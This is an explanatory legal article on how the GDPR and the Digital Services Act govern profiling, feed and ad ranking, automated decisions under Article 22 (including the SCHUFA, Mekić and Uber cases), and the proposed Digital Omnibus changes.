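# Rights to explanation and opt-out from profiling on online platforms under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act

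## What the two laws regulate and whom they bind

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) and *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) are its two main laws on how online platforms use personal data to decide what each person sees. The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles information about people, from a dentist's practice to a social network, and has applied since 25 May 2018. The DSA covers companies that carry or store other people's content online. It has applied generally since 17 February 2024, and to the largest services since a few months earlier. Article 2 of the DSA does not change data protection law, so a platform that personalises a feed has to satisfy both laws. A user who wants to know why a post appeared, or wants the personalisation to stop, can draw on rights from both.

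### How a feed gets its order

A social network holds far more posts than anyone will scroll through, so software chooses which ones to show each person based on a record of their behaviour. When a person follows an account, watches a video to the end or swipes past it after a second, the platform logs it. Freshfields' *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, lists browser history, cookies and engagement patterns among the data these systems use, and gives the number of factors they consider as "often millions".

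A model uses these records to estimate how likely the person is to react to each candidate post in various ways. In a typical design, the platform multiplies each estimate by a weight that reflects how much it values that reaction, adds up the results and ranks the posts by their totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing a video has a weight of 1, sharing it 5 and hiding it −20. If the person has a 60% chance of finishing video A, a 2% chance of sharing it and a 1% chance of hiding it, its score is 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the chances for video B are 40%, 10% and 0.5%, its score is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.8. Video B ranks higher, although the person is more likely to finish video A. The order depends on both the platform's predictions about the user and the weights it has chosen, so an explanation that covers only the predictions is incomplete.

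Platforms rank ads in much the same way, but they commonly multiply the predicted chance of a click by the advertiser's bid. A bid of €0.50 with a 5% chance of a click is worth 2.5 cents, so it beats a bid of €2 with a 1% chance, which is worth 2 cents. Facebook, TikTok and similar services sell their own ad space. On much of the rest of the web, ad networks place ads on other companies' sites and apps. These networks typically use tracking cookies or similar technology to recognise the same person from site to site and build a profile (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *The EU Digital Services Act*).

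### What the GDPR counts as profiling

Platforms can profile users without knowing their names, identifying them only by an account number or a cookie. The GDPR covers this data too, because Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and lists online identifiers among the things that can make someone identifiable. A log of what an account watched therefore counts as personal data even if the user signed up under a made-up name.

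The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that alone or with others determines the purposes and means of the processing. For a feed, the controller is normally the platform, because it decides to log viewing time and how to use the log. A cloud company that only stores the log on the platform's instructions is a "processor" and has fewer duties. Under Article 3, the GDPR also binds companies outside the Union that offer services, free or paid, to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there.

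Article 6 of the GDPR allows a controller to process personal data only if at least one of six legal bases applies: the person's consent, a contract with the person that makes the processing necessary, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests override them. Disputes over feeds and ads mostly concern consent, contract and legitimate interests. The choice of basis matters to users because they can withdraw consent at any time but have to object, under different rules, to processing based on legitimate interests.

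Profiling has its own definition in Article 4(4): "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data to evaluate certain personal aspects of a natural person. The article goes on to give examples of such aspects, among them economic situation, health, personal preferences, interests, behaviour and location. The definition has several elements, and as the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)* points out, they are cumulative:

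- The processing is automated. A moderator who reads someone's page and forms an opinion is not profiling. But the definition has no word such as "solely", so some human involvement does not take a system outside it.
- It works on personal data. Statistics from which nobody can identify an individual fall outside.
- Its use is to evaluate something about a person. Counting how many users in Lyon opened the app last night evaluates nobody in particular.

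The video ranker described above meets all of them because software does the processing, the log is personal data, and the output is a prediction of one person's behaviour. Helbing also notes that the term covers both analysing existing characteristics and predicting future ones, so a platform cannot avoid it by arguing that it only predicts clicks and does not assess who the user is.

The GDPR's definition of profiling contains no threshold of harm and does not require that a decision follow. Article 22 restricts only decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it applies to far fewer systems. The GDPR does not forbid profiling as such, but a platform needs a legal basis for it and must inform people and respect their rights. The disputes are about what each of these duties requires.

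Some of this may change, because the Commission has proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

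### The tiers of the DSA

The DSA adopts the GDPR's definition of profiling by cross-reference, but it classifies companies differently, by the type and size of their service. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

The DSA's lowest tier covers all intermediary services, meaning companies that transmit other people's information (such as internet access providers), store it temporarily to speed up transmission ("caching"), or host it. Hosting services have extra duties. Online platforms are the next tier up, and Article 3 of the DSA defines them as hosting services that store information at a user's request and also disseminate it to the public. Social networks and online marketplaces meet this definition, but web hosts generally do not, nor do newspapers with a comments section if the comments are a minor, ancillary feature. Most platform duties, including those on ads and recommender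 systems, exempt micro and small enterprises, which Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe as firms with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

The top tier consists of very large platforms, which are online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as such. The threshold corresponds to a tenth of the EU's population, as the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026) explains. The strictest duties do not apply until the Commission designates a platform, and it can withdraw a designation, as it did for the video site Stripchat in May 2025.

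On 6 November 2026 the European Commission's public list contained 28 currently designated services, of which 25 were platforms and three were search engines. YouTube reported 416.6 million monthly users in the EU, TikTok 135.9 million and Roblox, a gaming platform, 46.6 million. Most of these figures come from the companies, and the Commission reserves its judgement on how they count users. ChatGPT is on the list as a search engine. The Commission designated it on 31 August 2026 together with Reddit and Roblox, and all three have until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The first designations, in April 2023, carried the same four-month deadline, so the largest services had to comply with the DSA from August 2023, almost half a year before everyone else.

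Article 3(s) of the DSA defines a recommender system as a fully or partially automated system that a platform uses for suggesting specific information to users, prioritising it, or "otherwise determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed". This includes search results within a platform. The definition concerns what the system does with content, while the GDPR's definition of profiling concerns what happens to data about a person, so a platform can do one without the other. A recommender system can produce a list of the most-viewed videos in Belgium, identical for every visitor, without profiling any of them. Estimating a user's income is profiling even if the platform never uses the estimate to arrange anything.

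All but the smallest platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems (Article 27), avoid manipulative interface design (Article 25) and observe limits on targeted ads (Articles 26 and 28). Very large platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for a yearly independent audit, keep a public archive of ads and offer a version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. According to the European Parliament's summary of the agreed law, the last duty applies to both platforms and search engines.

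### Who enforces what

Each member state has an independent data protection authority that enforces the GDPR on its territory. Most platforms operate across the Union, however, and for cross-border processing Article 56 of the GDPR puts the authority in the country of the company's main establishment in the lead. The main establishment is the company's central administration in the Union, unless another office in the Union makes the decisions about the data and has the power to have them implemented. Other authorities are "concerned" if the processing substantially affects people in their country or if someone has complained to them. They see the lead authority's draft decision and can object to it. The EDPB (2019), the European board on which the national authorities sit, describes this cooperation as the general rule for cross-border cases, although an authority may handle a matter that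 substantially affects people only in its own country.

In practice, GDPR enforcement depends heavily on Ireland, where Google, Meta, TikTok and X have their European headquarters. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the drafters of the DSA wanted to avoid the same dependence, so they divided enforcement between the member states and the Commission. Every member state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator, and the country where an ordinary platform has its main establishment has exclusive powers over it. The Commission alone enforces the duties that apply only to very large platforms, including the duty to offer a non-profiling option. It may also enforce these platforms' other duties, such as the disclosure of main parameters, but the country of establishment may do so if the Commission has not opened proceedings. Without this division, Ireland would have been the sole supervisor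 of 17 of the 28 services on the Commission's list.

The Commission cannot fine a platform without warning. It usually opens proceedings and then sends preliminary findings, which explain why it has provisionally concluded that the platform broke the law but are not binding. The platform can examine the file and reply in writing before any final decision (European Commission, *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces*, 2026).

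The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A company that ignores an order can also face periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the more serious breaches of the GDPR, such as those of the basic principles and the conditions for consent, the law firm Bird & Bird gives the ceiling as €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (A lower ceiling of €10 million or 2% applies to organisational duties such as record-keeping.) For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €3 billion under the DSA and €2 billion under the GDPR. Below a turnover of about €333 million, the GDPR maximum is higher because €20 million exceeds 6% of turnover.

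People can also sue in the civil courts, whether or not an authority chooses to act. Article 79 of the GDPR lets them sue a controller, in the country where they live if they prefer, and Article 82 entitles them to compensation for material or non-material damage. Article 54 of the DSA likewise lets users seek compensation for loss caused by a breach, on terms that depend partly on national law. Under the DSA, a national court may not contradict a Commission decision on the same matter, and it should avoid conflict with one the Commission is still preparing, if necessary by pausing its own case.

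### One session, article by article

Marta is a hypothetical user, an adult living in Vienna. She uses the phone app of a hypothetical social network that has its EU headquarters in Dublin and that the Commission has designated as a very large platform.

When a user opens a video feed, the platform has scored several hundred candidates against her viewing history before the first video appears. This is profiling under Article 4(4) of the GDPR. The platform is the controller and needs a legal basis under Article 6. It must tell her what it does with her data (Articles 13 and 14) and give her a copy on request (Article 15). Whether she can also invoke Article 22 depends on how seriously the ranking affects her. Under the DSA, the platform must set out the main parameters of the ranking in its terms and conditions (Article 27) and offer her a feed without profiling (Article 38). If it hides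 that option or repeatedly prompts her to turn personalisation back on, Article 25 of the DSA applies, unless the GDPR or consumer law already covers the practice.

The fourth item is an ad for running shoes. Article 26 of the DSA entitles her to see at once that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it. She must also be able to find, directly from the ad, the main parameters used to target her. If the platform had selected her by inferring an illness from the videos she watches, Article 26(3) would forbid the ad, because health data is one of the special categories that Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strictly. If the platform were reasonably certain that she was a minor, Article 28 of the DSA would forbid any ad based on profiling with her data. As an adult who dislikes the targeting, she relies on the GDPR, which lets her withdraw her consent (Article 7) or object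 to the use of her data for direct marketing (Article 21).

Suppose Marta then posts a video of a street protest, and hardly anyone sees it. Which law helps her depends on the cause. If the platform demoted the video because it considered the content illegal or contrary to its terms, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to give her its reasons and tell her whether it used automated means in the decision. She has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge (Article 20), and the platform may not decide that complaint by software alone. She can also go to a certified dispute settlement body (Article 21), whose decision is not binding, or to court.

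If a platform ranks a creator's video low only because its system predicted that few people would watch, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act does not apply and the platform does not have to give her individual reasons. She would also have difficulty relying on the GDPR, because the profiling behind the ranking was largely of the viewers who might have been shown the video. Her claim is stronger if the platform also scored her as an author, for instance by rating how trustworthy her account is, because that score evaluates her.

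Marta can take a GDPR complaint to the Austrian data protection authority, which will normally have to work with its Irish counterpart as lead. She can take a DSA complaint to Austria's Digital Services Coordinator (Article 53), which assesses it and may pass it on to the Irish coordinator. But if her complaint is that the platform offers no feed without profiling, the Commission is the only public authority that can order it to provide one.

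## When profiling becomes an automated decision under GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR adds a stricter rule to the general conditions for profiling. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only on one of three grounds, and must usually let the person obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

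Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the rule in Article 22 to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended the idea to other decisions. The GDPR kept it and added an explicit mention of profiling.

### The conditions

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is made solely by automated means, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. Most of what happens on a platform fails at least one of these conditions.

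The GDPR does not define "decision", but according to Recital 71 in its explanatory preamble, a decision "may include a measure", so a platform can make one without notifying anyone. For example, a marketplace might give every seller a fraud score from 0 to 100 and suspend those who score above 90. Calculating the scores is profiling, and suspending a seller based on the score is a decision. If the marketplace used the scores only to estimate how many of its accounts are suspicious, it would be profiling its sellers without deciding anything about them.

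The main guidance on the word "solely" comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that the EDPB replaced. It adopted guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018, and the EDPB endorsed them that May. In the Working Party's view, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the results without properly reviewing them. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should look at all the relevant data. If the marketplace's reviewer confirms 400 suspensions an hour, or one every nine seconds, and has never reversed one, the decisions are still solely automated.

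The timing of human review also matters. An employee can take the decision outside Article 22 only by weighing the case before the suspension takes effect. If an employee first looks at it a week later because the seller complained, software alone has already made the decision. That later review is one of the safeguards Article 22 requires, though companies sometimes present it as proof that the article does not apply to them.

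Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise, such as when a company cancels a contract or an authority refuses a benefit. "Similarly significant" is much vaguer. Recital 71 gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The Working Party suggested asking how strongly the decision affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Neither the GDPR nor the Working Party's guidelines sets a threshold in money or time. Most disputes about platforms are about whether the effect is significant enough, because few people doubt that feed ranking is automated.

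### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Some lawyers concluded that a company may take automated decisions until the person affected objects, because Article 22 is worded as a "right" and comes directly after the right to object in the chapter on individuals' rights. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended this reading at length in 2021. The Working Party had taken the opposite view, that Article 22 forbids such decisions from the outset unless an exception applies.

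The structure of Article 22 favours the Working Party's reading. A company that relies on a contract or consent must offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. On Tosoni's reading, a company with no justification would owe the person neither until that person objected, so people would have the least protection where the company had the least reason to automate the decision. That reading also has a practical problem, because people often do not know that software has assessed them and so cannot object.

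The Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretation binds national courts, agreed with the Working Party in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. It called Article 22(1) "a prohibition in principle" and added that individuals do not have to invoke it for a breach to exist. A data protection authority can therefore act against a company even if no user has objected.

### Three exceptions and their safeguards

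Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision with significant effects in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Legitimate interests is a common legal basis for profiling under Article 6, but it is not one of the exceptions in Article 22. A platform may be able to rely on its legitimate interest in keeping out fraudsters to build a fraud score, but not to close accounts based solely on that score. It needs an Article 22 exception for those closures, as well as a legal basis under Article 6.

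The contract exception depends on how strictly one reads "necessary". The Working Party read it strictly, so an automated decision is not necessary if the company could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. It gave the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practicably sift them by hand, which may qualify. An employer with sixty applications would find it much harder to argue that automation is necessary. The Digital Omnibus would change this test, as explained below.

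When a company relies on a contract or explicit consent to make an automated decision, Article 22(3) requires it to at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. Neither a software-generated reply nor review by an employee who cannot reverse the decision meets this duty. If a law authorizes the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, so they can differ from country to country.

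Article 22(4) also limits automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as health data, to cases where the person has given explicit consent or there are grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law. The company needs suitable safeguards in both cases. Recital 71 states that automated decisions should not concern children. The articles contain no such ban, so the Working Party did not treat the recital as an absolute one, but it advised companies not to use the exceptions to make such decisions about children unless they have to, for instance to protect a child's welfare.

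### When a score is itself the decision

The marketplace in the earlier example both calculates the score and acts on it, but often different companies do these two things. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the results to banks, landlords and phone companies, but does not itself refuse anybody a loan.

A bank had turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse and, when it refused to intervene, took it to court. The administrative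 court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The Court reasoned that the GDPR uses the word "decision" broadly and that, under recital 71, a decision can include a measure, so the result of a calculation can qualify. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling. The score itself also affected people significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

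The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, people would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA knows, but it would have no duty to explain because it would not count as having made a decision. By treating the score as a decision, the Court placed the duties on the company that has the information.

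The ruling created a problem for credit agencies, which need one of the three exceptions to take automated decisions. They normally have neither a contract with the people they score nor their explicit consent, so they must rely on authorisation by law. Germany had a provision on credit scoring, but the Court of Justice had serious doubts about its compatibility with the GDPR and left the Wiesbaden court to examine it.

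Similar arrangements exist around platforms. Suppose a security firm scores new accounts for fraud risk and sells the scores to several dating apps. If the apps block nearly everyone with a high score, the firm is in much the same position as SCHUFA, provided that losing access to the apps is significant enough. If an app treats the score as one signal among many and often disregards it, the firm's calculation is probably not a decision. The Court did not say how often an app must disregard the score for this to be the case.

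In *SCHUFA*, the Court widened the meaning of "decision", but Article 22 still covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it does not cover every prediction inside a recommender system. An estimate that Marta, the user in Vienna from the previous section, has a 40% chance of finishing a video may count as a decision under this broader meaning, but it would fall outside Article 22 if it only moved the video up two places.

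### Feed rankings and targeted ads

An ordinary feed ranking meets two of the conditions, because software alone chooses what to show and that choice is at least arguably a decision. But seeing a cooking video before a football video changes nothing important in most people's lives, so Article 22 normally does not apply.

Some rankings can significantly affect people. If a job site's recommender system does not show a vacancy to a qualified person, that person may lose the chance to apply, and recital 71 includes recruitment among its examples of decisions with significant effects. A feed that keeps sending videos about extreme dieting to a teenager with an eating disorder could affect her health and behaviour for a long time. In a case like hers, the harm builds up over many rankings. Article 22 refers to "a decision", in the singular, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on whether a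 court may add up the effects of many small decisions.

In its Guidelines 3/2025 on how the DSA and the GDPR fit together, the EDPB accepted that using a recommender system to present particular content to a person can fall under Article 22, depending on the effects. It expects platforms to assess this for their own systems, and largely leaves them to decide when those effects are significant enough for the article to apply. The guidelines carry less weight than those of 2018 because the board adopted them on 11 September 2025 as a version for public consultation, which closed on 31 October.

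In its 2018 guidelines, the Working Party thought that targeted ads typically do not have a similarly significant effect. Its example is a mainstream online fashion shop that advertises to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region who are likely to be interested in clothes. But it said the answer could depend on how intrusive the profiling is (especially whether it tracks people across sites and devices), what people expect and want, how the ad reaches them, and whether the advertiser exploits knowledge of their vulnerabilities.

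The Working Party applied this to people in financial difficulty. If a company regularly shows someone in debt ads for high-interest loans, that person may accept the offers and fall further into debt. The same ad could leave a well-paid engineer unaffected, so whether its effect is significant depends on whom the system selects and why. The word "regularly" suggests that repeated exposure counts towards significance, which would also help the teenager's case in the dieting example.

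A lender could reasonably argue that most ads decide nothing, since people are free to ignore them. The argument is weaker when a system picks out people because they are short of money, because it is designed to reach them when they are least able to refuse, and the Working Party's criteria include effects on a person's behaviour and choices. No Court of Justice ruling settles the question, and the Working Party's guidelines do not bind the Court.

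If Article 22 does apply to the loan ad, the advertiser and the platform would need explicit consent, because they do not need to target people in debt to perform a contract with them and no law authorises them to do so. The DSA bans ad targeting based on special categories of data, but being in debt is not one of those categories. An adult whom a lender targets in this way may therefore have a stronger argument under Article 22 than under the DSA.

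### The hidden demotion of an account

Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher in law and technology, noticed in October 2023 that other people had trouble finding his account on X. He had shared an article critical of the European Commission's proposal on detecting child sexual abuse material. X's automated system had wrongly connected the post with child sexual exploitation, and X had reduced the visibility of his account without telling him, a practice commonly called shadow banning. X later lifted the restriction.

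Mekić asked X for his data and for information about the automated decision. X replied that Article 22 did not apply, partly because he could still log in, post and read, so the restriction had not affected him significantly. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court found that the restriction was an automated decision and had affected him significantly, since he used the account for his professional work. X therefore had to give him meaningful information about how it had reached the decision. In a separate judgment the next day, the same court found that X had broken its paid subscription contract with him and its duties under the DSA to explain restrictions and provide a usable point of contact.

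The case shows that a platform can take a decision under Article 22 without closing an account or deleting a post. It is less certain how far the judgment applies to other cases, because it comes from a lower court in one country and relied on Mekić's professional use of the account. Someone who only shares personal posts with friends would find it harder to prove that the same restriction significantly affected them.

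Mekić could also point to a specific measure against him, because X restricted his account after its system flagged something he had posted. A creator whose videos rank low because of predictions about viewers may lose just as much income, but will find it much harder to identify such a measure.

### Drivers who lose their accounts

Courts have given their clearest rulings on what counts as human involvement in cases about ride-hailing apps. Drivers can't work if they are locked out of the app, so it is hard to dispute that the decision significantly affects them. The companies have mostly argued instead that people took part in the decisions.

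Several drivers, most of them British, sued Uber and its Indian competitor Ola in Amsterdam, where both companies had their European bases. Uber had deactivated some of the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' systems had assessed them, and their right to that information depended on whether Article 22 covered the decisions. In March 2021 the district court accepted Uber's explanation that a specialised team had examined the fraud signals before Uber deactivated the accounts, and ruled that the deactivations were not solely automated decisions.

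On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling. Uber had not shown what its employees had done, how qualified they were or how much they had influenced the outcome, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before Uber dismissed them. The court concluded that the human contribution was hardly more than symbolic. The appeal ruling puts the burden of proof on Uber, which can produce records of its review team's work, rather than on drivers, who cannot know what happened inside that team.

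The Court of Appeal also held that Article 22 covered Ola's fraud probability scores and the earnings profiles it used to distribute rides. Neither dismissed anyone, but both influenced how much work drivers received. Distributing rides is closer to what a recommender system does than deactivating drivers is. Software that decides which driver gets a ride resembles software that decides which video gets a viewer, except that the driver's income depends on it directly. Creators who live off their views might use the same reasoning, although the drivers could show that the system had evaluated them personally.

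In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began in 2020, when a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, drivers with low customer ratings lost their accounts temporarily, then permanently if their ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

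Uber disputes much of this. It told Sterling (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that its policies include human review and a way to contest suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes fraud suspensions, so it is little help in estimating the total. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled on the fine.

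Even if Uber is right that fraud suspensions were short, they may still have been significant. A driver suspended for three days loses three days' income, usually a much greater loss than being unable to open a video app for that long. Uber's appeal procedure would not settle the matter either, because drivers can contest a suspension only after software has imposed it. Sterling reports that the fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far, behind only the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. Companies can no longer assume that Article 22 matters only when somebody asks for an explanation.

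### The proposal to rewrite the article

In November 2025, while courts and regulators were applying Article 22 more widely, the European Commission proposed two changes to it. They are part of the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws.

Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions. The Commission first proposed to say instead that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing", but only in the three listed situations. This changes little logically, since a decision outside those situations would remain unlawful, and "only where" arguably expresses a prohibition more clearly than "right". But the text would no longer state an individual right, and opening with a permission may lead courts to read the exceptions more generously.

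The second change has more practical effect. The Commission wanted to allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". For example, an online shop that lets customers pay in instalments might receive thirty applications a day. An employee could assess all thirty, so on the Working Party's strict reading the shop does not need to automate the decision and cannot use the contract exception. Under the Commission's text, an employee's ability to do the work would no longer rule out the exception. The shop would still have to provide a human review if a rejected customer asked for one.

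The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. The Commission's version of Article 22 soon met resistance in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. On 20 February, the Council presidency, which chairs the negotiations, circulated a compromise text (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the governments' apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22.

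In April the presidency returned to the article with a new draft, after further considering the regulators' joint opinion. The accompanying note to governments, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that preserves "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and keeps the provision as a right of the individual. But the draft also keeps the Commission's idea about contracts, in recital 38. According to the note, a company that relies on the contract exception should not have to show that the decision could be taken only by automated means.

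The Council of the EU's revised draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), has the same combination. Article 22 again begins with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Under Recital 38, a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it, and should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. The company thus compares automated systems with each other, without having to consider whether to employ a person instead.

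Recital 38 would help courts interpret Article 22, but it would not bind them as an article does, and the Court of Justice does not allow a recital to override an article's wording. The word "necessary" would remain in Article 22, and the Court has read it strictly elsewhere in the GDPR. In a 2023 case about Meta's use of personal data, it held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to the contract's purpose. A court could use recital 38 to relax that standard for automated decisions, or give more weight to earlier rulings. Companies could cite the recital in their defence, but they would not have the certainty that the Commission's version of the article would have given them.

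AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a Czech technology association, reports that the Council took the package off its agenda at the end of June after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that the governments adopted a 179-page negotiating mandate on 21 October. The May draft is five months older than the mandate, so its wording is only a guide to the governments' final position on Article 22.

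Parliament had no position when Rijo wrote on 25 October. Its committees on civil liberties and on industry had published a joint draft in June, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes as largely preserving the safeguards for automated decisions from an earlier draft. The joint draft is a starting point for Parliament, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores politicians by their proposals, has since counted more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR. The present Article 22 continues to apply until Parliament and the Council agree on a common text.

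### The arguments over the change

The Commission presented the package as a way to reduce costs. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers the whole package, of which Article 22 is a small part. The argument specific to Article 22 is about legal certainty. A person could make almost any decision that software makes, if the company hired enough people and the customer were willing to wait. On a very strict reading of "necessary", the contract exception would therefore cover almost nothing, which is presumably not what the legislators intended. A lender that promises an answer within two minutes cannot easily tell today whether its business model is lawful.

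Human review also has drawbacks for the people it is supposed to protect, because it takes longer and two employees may judge the same application differently. Some customers may be better off with a consistent automated decision that a person can correct afterwards than with a tired reviewer at the start. This argument is strongest when a company can reverse the decision quickly and cheaply, such as when an instalment purchase goes through a day late. It is weaker for a driver who gets an account back after six weeks, having already lost six weeks' income.

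The Council's more cautious approach disappointed business groups. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, a statement by Sweden's main employers' organisation, Svenskt Näringsliv, describes the omnibus as having taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. The complaint is about the Council's retreat on the GDPR as a whole, not automated decisions in particular.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and treats the Commission's proposal as weakening it. The main objection to the new contract test is that it removes the comparison with a human, which now stops a company from automating a decision merely because that is cheaper. The remaining safeguards help people only after the decision. People have to find out that software made it, understand what went wrong and put their case to a company that holds all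 the information, often while they are without the loan or the job.

If Uber's figure is right, it deactivated 126 drivers across Europe over low ratings in 2021, or two to three a week. A company of its size could easily have had someone examine each case beforehand, so under the Working Party's test it could hardly claim that automation was necessary. Under recital 38, Uber's ability to have a human decide these cases would no longer defeat that claim by itself. Uber would still have to show that the decision was necessary for its contract with the drivers, and to offer them a human review on request.

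The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU, has gone further than the Commission proposed. Since 5 February 2026, it has generally allowed companies to make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter rules for special categories of data, as Rijo explains. British companies do not have to fit ordinary automated decisions into one of three exceptions. The Council's drafts keep that requirement, so an EU platform that wants software to suspend a seller's account would still need a contract that makes the decision necessary, a law that authorises it, or the seller's explicit consent.

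## The right to an explanation under the GDPR

People can hardly contest an automated decision if they do not know how the company reached it. Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR list what a controller has to tell people about the use of their data. For years lawyers disagreed about whether these articles entitle anyone to the reasons for a particular decision. The Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, though only for decisions under Article 22.

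### What the articles promise

Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) use the same wording. A controller must tell people if it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". It must also explain the significance of the processing and its likely consequences for them.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 differ in when a company must provide information. Under Article 13, a company that collects data directly from a person, for instance when they open an account, must provide the information at that moment. If the company got the data elsewhere, Article 14 gives it a reasonable period of no more than a month. Under Article 15, a person can request information at any time, including after a decision has gone against them, and the company must normally answer within a month, free of charge.

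None of these articles contains the word "explanation". Recital 71 lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards for automated decisions, but Article 22(3), the binding provision on safeguards, does not include it.

### The dispute before the GDPR applied

After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, journalists and researchers widely reported that it would give people a right to an explanation of any decision by an algorithm. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR gives people only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. Selbst and Powles (2018) defended the right to an explanation in *“Meaningful Information” and the Right to Explanation*.

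The sceptics relied partly on the drafting history. An earlier draft of the GDPR contained a right to an explanation of specific decisions, but the legislators left it out of the final articles, apparently on purpose. It remained only in a recital, which cannot create a right by itself. Selbst and Powles based the right on Articles 13 to 15 instead. They argued that meaningful information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, whether or not the law uses that word.

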